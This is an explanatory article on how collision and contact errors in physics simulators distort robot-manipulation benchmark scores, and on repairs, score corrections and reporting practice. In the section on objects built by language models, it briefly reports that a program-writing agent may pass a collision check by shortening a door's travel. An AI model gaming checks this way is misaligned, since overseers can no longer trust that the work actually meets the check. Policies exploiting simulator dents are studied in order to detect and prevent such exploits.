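PhysX lets users limit how fast it pushes overlapping bodies apart. At 1 m/s, removing an overlap of 21.5 mm takes about 22 milliseconds, or five to six simulation steps instead of one. Zhou and colleagues tested the limit on 36 failed episodes from five tasks in which the robot places or stacks objects, switching it on just before the first artifact. The exact value made little difference up to 1 m/s. Limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 m/s each turned 27 or 28 of the failures into successes, and a limit of 2 m/s did so for 23.

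The obvious next step is to leave the limit on permanently, but this damaged other tasks. The table compares new runs under a permanent limit of 1 m/s with the original results, for LingBot-VA and for HyVLA, a second robot policy:

| Task | LingBot-VA, no limit | LingBot-VA, limit | HyVLA, no limit | HyVLA, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place can in basket | 67 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
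| Stack three bowls | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stack two bowls | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Place bread in basket | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Place object in basket | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 of 22 |
| Open microwave | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | – | – |

LingBot-VA's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. HyVLA's fell by about as much, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the limit changes the task but do not say how. At 1 m/s the solver can still remove 4 mm of overlap per step, so the limit should not affect ordinary shallow contacts. These tasks may regularly involve deeper overlaps, such as when the gripper squeezes an object or presses it against the basket. Whatever the reason, the limit is better suited to replaying a suspicious episode than to running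 a whole benchmark.

### Correcting the false contact itself

Correcting the faulty threshold in PhysX removes false contacts without slowing the response to real ones. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA for 100 new episodes of the five tasks with each repair. Artifacts occurred in 12 episodes with the released engine, 6 with a contact offset of 1 mm, 3 with the persistent contact manifold switched off, and none with the corrected threshold. The correction hardly changed LingBot-VA's success on 39 other tasks, which went from 721 of 780 episodes to 719, so it did not have the side effect that the speed limit had.

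Correcting the code fixes only one fault, and someone has to find the faulty line first. In HyVLA's 100 episodes with the corrected threshold, one piece of bread still flew off another at 2.4 m/s. The false contacts from PhysX's GPU code need a separate repair.

### Methods that rule out overlaps

Rigid IPC, the research simulator mentioned earlier, prevents overlaps instead of removing them. It extends a method called incremental potential contact, which adds an energy that pushes surfaces apart when the distance *d* between them falls below a small value *d*₀:

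*b*(*d*) = −(*d* − *d*₀)² ln(*d* / *d*₀)

This energy is zero at *d*₀ and grows without limit as *d* approaches zero, so the surfaces never touch. The simulator also checks each object's whole path during a step, which stops a fast object from jumping through a thin wall.

Zhou and colleagues ran 13 contact scenes in Rigid IPC, MuJoCo and PhysX, and counted an error if an object exceeded 1.5 times the speed it would reach by falling from the highest starting point. The only error was the light cube that shot out in PhysX. Rigid IPC always kept objects at least 0.09 mm apart. MuJoCo allows overlaps but also had no errors, so on this test its soft contacts prevented explosions as well as Rigid IPC's guarantee against overlap did.

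The guarantee makes simulation slow. Narang and colleagues report that a rigid-body simulator of this type ran a single nut and bolt, without friction, at 1/350 of real time. At that speed, a two-second attempt at opening a drawer would take about 12 minutes, and the 10,000 attempts in one of ManiSkill's training runs would take 81 days, run one after another. Simpler scenes run faster. The method also needs a starting scene without overlaps, so a swollen drawer that already intersects its cabinet would need a new shape first.

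Another option is to replace the engine's collision response with a learned model tuned on real impacts. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on 100,000 MuJoCo collisions to predict how two objects move after an impact. It then used recordings of about ten real impacts to estimate friction and damping and to briefly retrain the network. On a real robot that had to push a block to a target with repeated hits, policies trained with this network succeeded twice as often as those trained with MuJoCo's collision response. But each pair of shapes needs its own network, and the network covers only brief impacts, so a steady pull on a drawer handle would still depend on the original solver.

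### Discounting experience with deep overlaps

Tang and colleagues left the simulator as it was and changed how much the policy learned from each episode. If *d* is the deepest overlap between peg and socket in an episode, their best method multiplies the episode's return by

*w* = 1 − tanh(*d* / ε) if *d* is at most 1 mm, and discards the episode otherwise

The constant ε sets how quickly the weight falls as the overlap grows. If ε were 1 mm, an episode would keep 80% of its return at an overlap of 0.2 mm, 54% at 0.5 mm and 24% at 1 mm. Forcing the peg through the rim therefore yields a lower return than inserting it cleanly.

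On a real robot, the resulting policy fully inserted 46 of 60 pegs. Tang and colleagues did no real-robot tests of a policy trained without the rule, so the rule's effect on transfer is unknown.

The rule suits overlaps that the policy can avoid. If a drawer and its cabinet always overlap by 2 mm, the rule would discard every episode. It would also miss the dent, since a fingertip can rest in a dent without overlapping anything. It would miss false contacts too, because it measures the distance between the meshes and does not use the engine's contact list.

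More recent work on assembly also corrects the policy after training. *SPARR* (2026) reports that assembly policies trained in simulation usually succeed on real robots up to about 80% of the time. It therefore trains a second policy on the real robot to add corrections to the first policy's commands. This can compensate for errors that nobody has identified, but it requires the real-world training that simulation was meant to avoid. Small corrections are also unlikely to fix a policy that drags a drawer by a dent, because the real drawer requires a different grip.

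### Rewarding the right kind of contact

A reward can also discourage an exploit directly. In the earlier example, dragging a drawer by its dent worked 98% of the time in simulation and hooking the handle worked 90%. If an open drawer earns one point, subtracting more than 0.08 points whenever the gripper touches the drawer front makes hooking the better choice. However, the designer has to anticipate the exploit, and the penalty also applies to harmless touches.

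A policy's success also depends on how its reward measures progress. Tang and colleagues compared four measures of how well a peg lined up with its target position. The policy trained with a measure based on the signed distance field of the peg in its target position succeeded in 88.6% of simulated trials, compared with 54.2% for the best of the other three. This reward accounts for the peg's detailed shape but not for how the peg reached its position, so it cannot replace a rule about overlap.

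### Randomising the physics or the shape

Many researchers vary friction, mass and other properties during training so that a policy does not depend on one exact value. This helps if the simulated friction is too high, because a weak pinch will fail in the episodes with low friction. It does not remove a dent. Take the smooth block from the earlier example, where two fingers squeeze with 20 newtons each and the drawer takes 35 newtons to open:

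| Coefficient of friction | Greatest pull on the flat block | Greatest pull with 30-degree dents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 newtons | 35 newtons |
| 0.3 | 12 newtons | 42 newtons |
| 0.5 | 20 newtons | 61 newtons |

The robot can open the drawer at all three values with the dents, but at none with the flat block. Randomising friction may even make the robot more likely to use the dents, because a grip that relies on a slope is less sensitive to friction than a pinch on a flat surface. Changing the drawer's mass alters how quickly it moves but leaves the dents where they are. Moving the whole cabinet between episodes does not help either, since the dents move with it and the robot can find them again from the camera image.

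Varying the decomposition would address the dent itself. A researcher could prepare several collision shapes for the same visual mesh, with different thresholds or numbers of pieces, or with the mesh turned to a different angle before CoACD cuts it. Each episode would then use one of them at random. If a share *p* of the shapes has the dent, dragging the drawer succeeds with probability

0.98*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

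Hooking the handle succeeds 90% of the time, so dragging is better only if *p* is above 0.91. If half of the shapes have the dent, dragging works 54% of the time. The robot cannot see which shape it has, because the visual mesh is always the same. It could still learn to feel for the dent first and switch to the handle if its finger slips. This would waste time on a real drawer but would usually open it.

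This remedy works only for errors that differ between the versions. Convex hulls always add material to a hollow surface, so every version of a drawer may be slightly too wide. If every threshold is too loose to preserve a handle's opening, the policy will never practise hooking the handle. At least one version must be accurate enough for the correct method to work.

Preparing 20 versions of an object would take an hour or more at the speeds that Wei and colleagues measured for CoACD, but it would only have to be done once. On some software, a policy would also have to train on one version after another. For example, Newton's GPU version of MuJoCo cannot yet simulate different models in parallel, according to Newton's manual.

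An extension of Wei and colleagues' drawer experiment would show whether training on varied collision shapes reduces a policy's dependence on any single shape's errors. Every cabinet already had both a V-HACD and a CoACD version, so one policy could be trained on both and tested on a third, more accurate one.

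## What collision errors do to benchmark scores

Repairing a simulator makes future scores more accurate but doesn't correct published ones. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways to correct old scores, using the five RoboTwin tasks where most contact artifacts occurred. In these tasks, the robot puts a can, bread or another object into a basket, or stacks two or three bowls. LingBot-VA attempted 260 episodes and succeeded in 216. SimuGuard detected an artifact in 59 of the episodes, of which 40 were failures and 19 were successes.

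### Four ways to score the same episodes

The other 201 episodes include 197 successes and four failures. In a simulator that never throws objects, the success rate would be 75.8% (197/260) if all 59 episodes with an artifact failed and 98.5% (256/260) if they all succeeded. The true rate lies between these bounds as long as SimuGuard missed no artifact that changed an outcome. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 201 unflagged episodes in a repaired engine, three of the four failures became successes, so SimuGuard missed at most three such artifacts.

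Each of the four scores below fills the gap between the bounds with a different assumption:

| Score | LingBot-VA | HyVLA | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 216/260 = 83.1% | 90/100 = 90.0% | The policy is responsible for every throw |
| Replay | (216 + 21 − 10)/260 = 87.3% | (90 + 4 − 3)/100 = 91.0% | The policy would have given the same commands without the throw |
| Exclusion | 197/201 = 98.0% | 86/90 = 95.6% | Episodes with an artifact are as hard as the others |
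| New episodes with a permanent speed limit | 148/170 = 87.1% | 80/102 = 78.4% | The limit changes nothing that the task needs |

For the replay score, Zhou and colleagues reran the recorded commands and limited the thrown object's separation speed to 1 m/s, from 0.1 seconds before the first artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. With LingBot-VA, 21 failed episodes became successes and 10 successful episodes became failures. They prefer this score because it changes the physics of only one object for 0.3 seconds. The result depends on how they apply the limit. When they applied it to every object until the end of the episode, 32 failures became successes and 9 successes became failures, which gives a score of 91.9%. Scores across the versions they tried range from 86.2% to 91.9%.

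The assumption behind the permanent limit is false, since the limit made some basket tasks much harder, as the previous section described.

### Successes that came from a throw

The 10 successes that failed on replay were almost certainly accidents rather than learned exploits. Eight of them are from the can task, where a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket. On this task LingBot-VA succeeded in 51 of 53 episodes without an artifact (96%) and in 16 of 37 with one (43%), so training that rewards success would steer a policy away from the throws if the policy could control them. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, also throw the can.

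A replay can fail even if the policy placed the can well. The speed limit slows the throw but leaves the false contact in place, so the engine may still push the can over the rim. The later commands can also be wrong for the replay, because the policy chose them after seeing the can somewhere else. The replay score counts these cases as failures, so it may be too low.

### Scores in the repaired engine

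Running new episodes in an engine without the fault avoids these problems. With the corrected threshold in PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes of the five tasks, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine. Its success rate on 39 other tasks stayed at 92%.

The evidence from success counts alone is modest for LingBot-VA. Of the 83 starting scenes the two engines shared, the policy succeeded in both engines on 73, only in the repaired engine on 8, and only in the released one on 2. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. Zhou and colleagues tested HyVLA on more episodes, and its successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300 while episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. A rise in successes that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

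LingBot-VA scores 98% on the repaired engine and HyVLA scores 97%, close to their exclusion scores of 98.0% and 95.6%. Judged against these results, the replay scores of 87.3% and 91.0% are much too low, although Zhou and colleagues recommend them as the best single estimate.

Excluding the affected episodes works well here because both policies are strong. With a weak policy it corrects the score too little, because this kind of throw usually happens after the robot has done the hard part. Suppose a policy places the can correctly in 40 of 100 episodes and never reaches the basket in the other 60. If the engine then throws 10 of those 40 cans out of the basket, the reported success rate is 30%. Excluding those 10 episodes raises it to 30/90, or 33%, but the policy would score 40% in a simulator without this error.

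### Rankings and real robots

HyVLA leads LingBot-VA by 90.0% to 83.1% in the reported scores for the five tasks, but trails by 95.6% to 98.0% with exclusion. This is weak evidence that the artifacts reversed the ranking. LingBot-VA's 260 episodes include 90 of the can task, its worst, while HyVLA ran 20 episodes of each task. If all five tasks count equally, LingBot-VA's reported score rises to 85.6%. When LingBot-VA later ran 20 new episodes of each task in the released engine, it succeeded in 89 of 100, almost the same as HyVLA's 90. In the repaired engine, their scores of 98% and 97% are also too close to rank them.

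Zhou and colleagues then compared five models on a real two-armed robot. They trained each model on 100 real demonstrations per task and tested it ten times on each of three tasks: stacking bowls, stacking blocks and placing objects in a basket.

| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
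| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

Repairing the engine raised the rank correlation between simulation and reality from 0.40 to 0.97, mostly because HyVLA dropped from first place to fourth. The ordinary correlation between the success rates was already 0.94 before the repair, because StarVLA is far behind the others in every column, and it rose to 0.99. If the 200 additional episodes are included in HyVLA's score in the repaired engine, HyVLA moves up to third and the rank correlation is 0.87.

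The real results are also too close to settle the models' order. The top four are within 4 successes of each other out of 30 trials, a difference that could easily be luck. The comparison is consistent with the repair making the benchmark more accurate, but five models with 30 trials each are too few to establish that.

### Scenes that never enter the score

Artifacts can also affect a benchmark before the policy runs. To remove impossible scenes, RoboTwin first tries its scripted demonstration on each starting scene and skips the scene if the demonstration fails. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes. However, 16 of the failed demonstrations contained an artifact, and 13 of those passed when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the speed limit, so most of the skipped scenes were probably solvable.

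If some scenes are more prone to false contacts, this filter removes them and makes the fault look rarer than it is. Because of the filter, a policy may also be tested on different scenes in two versions of the engine. On the same 60 scenes, the repair raised the number of successful demonstrations from 51 to 59 for the can and from 30 to 36 for the three bowls.

Across all 50 tasks, RoboTwin skipped 968 scenes while scoring 2,060 episodes. The number of skipped scenes ranged from none for several tasks to 272 for putting an object in a cabinet. Zhou and colleagues checked the cause only for the can, so the other skipped scenes may have had different problems.

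### The case that the effect is small

Across whole benchmarks, removing the episodes with real artifacts usually changes the score by about two percentage points or less:

| Benchmark and policy | Episodes | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| RoboTwin, HyVLA | 220 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| RoboLab, π0.5-DROID | 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab, GR00T N1.7-DROID | 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
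| RoboCasa, XR-1 | 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| RoboDojo, InternW0 | 360 | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| RoboDojo, XR-1 | 40 | 40.0% | 48.5% |

The exception, XR-1 on RoboDojo, rests on 40 episodes of four tasks, of which 7 had an artifact.

RoboDojo's developers also publish real-robot results for a number of models, and Zhou and colleagues ran eight of these models in simulation on the seven tasks that exist both in simulation and on real robots. The rank correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.81 both before and after the correction, and no two models changed places. X-VLA scored 15.8% in simulation and 3.3% on real robots, and the correction raised its simulated score to 16.7%. The artifacts that SimuGuard detects evidently don't explain why this model scored higher in simulation than on real robots.

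Part of the reason for the small corrections is arithmetic. If a share *f* of the episodes contains artifacts and all of them failed, exclusion turns a success rate *s* into

*s* / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 5%, exclusion raises a success rate of 2% to only 2.1%, but one of 90% to 94.7%. Most of the models on RoboDojo scored below 20%, so exclusion could hardly have changed their scores.

### Where the errors concentrate

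A benchmark-wide average also hides large errors in a few tasks. In RoboTwin, 23% of LingBot-VA's episodes on the five container tasks had an artifact, compared with about 1% on the other 45 tasks. Excluding the episodes with artifacts raises its success rate from 74.4% to 96.2% for the can and from 76% to 100% for the three bowls.

Someone choosing a policy to pack containers would care more about these tasks than about the average. They would also need to know how much small details of the scene affect the scores. When Zhou and colleagues raised the can's mass from 10 to 100 grams, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 74.4% to 95.6%, as large a change as exclusion makes.

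Two points can also matter when strong policies compete for first place. If a new method beats LingBot-VA's 90.8% by two points, its lead is about as large as the increase LingBot-VA would get from excluding the artifacts.

The corrections cover only errors that suddenly set an object moving, so they leave out filled handles and dents. The benchmarks in the table also vary in how much they involve drawers and doors. Pham notes that RoboLab largely avoids objects with moving parts, so we can learn little about such objects from its small correction.

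### When training and test objects share the same errors

Benchmarks often keep some objects out of training to check whether a policy has learned a general skill. This test detects a policy that relies on errors found in only one object, but not one that relies on errors the training and test objects share. If the same program decomposed all the drawers with the same settings, it probably filled in handles and left dents in similar ways on all of them.

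In the earlier example, a policy that drags drawers open by their dents succeeds on 98% of drawers with a usable dent and 10% of the others. If half the drawers in both the training and test sets have such a dent, the policy scores 54% on each set. A researcher would see no drop on the unfamiliar drawers and might conclude that the skill is general. On accurate copies of the test drawers, the policy would score 10%.

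A high score on such a test set is therefore evidence only that the policy can open new drawers whose collision shapes came from the same process. To support a claim about real drawers, researchers need test shapes from a more accurate source or trials on a real robot. None of the benchmarks discussed here reports a score on a second set of collision shapes.

### Objects built by language models

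Builders can now add variety by having AI models generate objects, but the new objects also have errors. *Towards Physically Grounded Articulated 3D Assets* (2026) tested Articraft, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs that build 3D objects with moving parts. Of the objects it generated for three RoboTwin tasks, 5 of 9 laptops and 3 of 6 microwaves loaded into the simulator without trouble but had incorrect collision shapes that made the robot's grasp fail. All six light switches worked.

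The paper's own system, ARTISAN, adds a separate reviewing agent and checks each object in MuJoCo for colliding parts and stability. All 21 of its objects for these tasks worked. The physical checks accounted for most of the reduction in collisions. Without them, the share of tested joint positions with colliding parts rose from 1.9% to 35.7% when joints were moved one at a time. The agent that writes the program may pass the collision check by shortening a door's travel, and the reviewing agent also guards against this.

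Results were worse on eight tasks from RoboCasa365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks. The researchers first checked that each object stayed stable and could reach the task's goal, then tried to generate successful demonstrations with it:

| Source of the objects | Passed the physical check | Also produced demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 78 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| ARTISAN | 76 of 80 | 35 of 80 |
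| Articraft | 31 of 80 | 6 of 80 |

Failure to produce demonstrations isn't always caused by a collision error. One ARTISAN kettle had a hinged button where the original had a sliding one, so the motion copied from the original kettle did not operate it. An object needed one success in 50 attempts to continue, then 50 successes in up to 3,000 attempts, so it could pass with a success rate of only 1.7%.

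The researchers then trained π0.5 on the objects that passed and tested it on unseen benchmark objects. On RoboCasa365, it succeeded 39% of the time after training on the benchmark's own objects, 27% with ARTISAN's, 5% with Articraft's, and 43% with the benchmark's and ARTISAN's together. Testing on objects from a different source makes it harder for a policy to benefit from errors specific to the generated objects. But the training sets also differ in the number, appearance and mechanisms of their objects, so these results do not isolate the effect of collision shapes.

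### Shortcuts in a simulator that works

A benchmark can give misleading scores even when the physics is right. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five widely used suites: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. They took the simulators as given and asked whether a high score requires the ability researchers think it measures.

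The first test used a deliberately limited policy with about 90 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of most leading models. It cannot read instructions and receives only a code for the task. On three of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, it scored 98.8% to 100%, within one percentage point of the best published result. A high score on those tasks therefore doesn't show that a policy understands language. The same design scored 60.4% on RoboTwin, where the best result was 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79.2%.

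CALVIN scores a policy by how many tasks it completes in a chain of five. During training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the test always puts them in the same places. In their audit, Jiang and colleagues also tested policies with new positions drawn from the training range. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and two other policies' averages fell by 0.75 and 0.50. Fixed positions could also hide a collision error if no block starts near the faulty piece of the table, or exaggerate it if a block starts there in every episode.

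SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation, but most of those policies are trained on real demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues instead recorded 120 scripted demonstrations in the simulator, under conditions close to those of the test. Small policies trained on these succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, a far larger model trained on a broad range of data. A policy trained in the test simulator can also learn that simulator's contact errors.

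Many claimed improvements are also hard to verify. Jiang and colleagues calculated how often the published averages alone were enough to prove that a new method beat the previous best. They were enough for only 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin. The other improvements may be real, but in many cases the average is not enough to tell.

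For two policies that each attempt the same scenes once, their test is approximately

*z* = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

A win is a scene where only the new policy succeeds, and a loss is one where only the old policy does. Suppose the new policy succeeds in six more of 100 scenes than the old one. With 6 wins and no losses, *z* is 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.64. With 20 wins and 14 losses, *z* is 1.0, a difference chance could easily produce. The policies' average success rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each scene.

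### Successes that would do damage

A success check that examines only the final state also ignores what the robot did on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to existing LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks without changing the tasks. An episode counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object the robot should leave alone moves more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilts by more than 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

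Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes broke at least one rule. The most successful policy there, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, had a success rate of 81.9% but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

These rules would catch some exploits that a success check misses, such as shoving a cabinet's contents aside to reach a goal. But they rely on the simulator's own forces, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these forces is partly an artifact of the engine. In the LIBERO episode where MuJoCo miscalculated the contact between a mug and a microwave, it reported a force of 412 newtons. Under a 200-newton rule, that force would count as a violation by the policy, and it would get the highest severity score because the benchmark's scale reaches its maximum at 400 newtons.

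In LIBERO episodes that broke a force rule, the force typically stayed above the limit for a single control step. A hard knock from the robot or a false contact could cause this, so we can't tell from its duration whether the force was real. Fan and colleagues found that halving the force limits changed the safety rankings more than their other moderate adjustments did, so errors in contact force could affect those rankings too.

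In a small trial on a real arm, which covered only two kinds of rule, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe, so not all unsafe successes come from the simulator. Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels to retrain π0.5, which raised its share of safe episodes on one set of LIBERO tasks from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. It would be worth checking the highest forces against the objects' actual positions before training on such labels more widely, because a policy could otherwise learn to avoid contacts that exist only in the simulator.

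### What a benchmark should report

Zhou and colleagues recommend recording every physics step, publishing the number of episodes with an artifact beside each success rate, and giving the rate without those episodes. If an artifact is frequent, they advise repairing the engine and running the policies again. For LingBot-VA on the five container tasks, a useful entry would state:

- 216 successes in 260 episodes, or 83.1%
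- artifacts in 40 failures and 19 successes
- 197 successes in the 201 episodes without an artifact, or 98.0%
- bounds of 75.8% and 98.5%
- 105 starting scenes skipped because the scripted demonstration failed
- PhysX version 5.3.1, with a time step of 4 ms and a contact offset of 10 mm

The separate counts for failures and successes matter because accidental successes can offset accidental failures and leave the average score almost unchanged. Where an automatic detector raises many false alarms, as SimuGuard does on RoboLab and RoboDojo, the entry should also give the number of flags a person checked and how many of those were real errors.

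Jiang and colleagues ask benchmark developers to publish the outcome of every test scene and to state in advance how large a gain must be to count as an improvement. Publishing the outcomes would also let other researchers recalculate old scores after someone finds a new fault, without rerunning every policy. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts episodes into four groups by success and safety, partly to separate careful behaviour from lucky success.

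None of these measures would reveal a dent that helps every policy. To make such a dent detectable, a benchmark needs to publish its collision shapes and the program, version and settings that produced them, and state whether the test objects went through the same process. It should also score each leading policy on a second, more accurate set of shapes for at least some of the test objects. For a drawer task, this might mean decomposing 20 drawers again with open handles and smooth fronts, then running about 200 episodes on each version.
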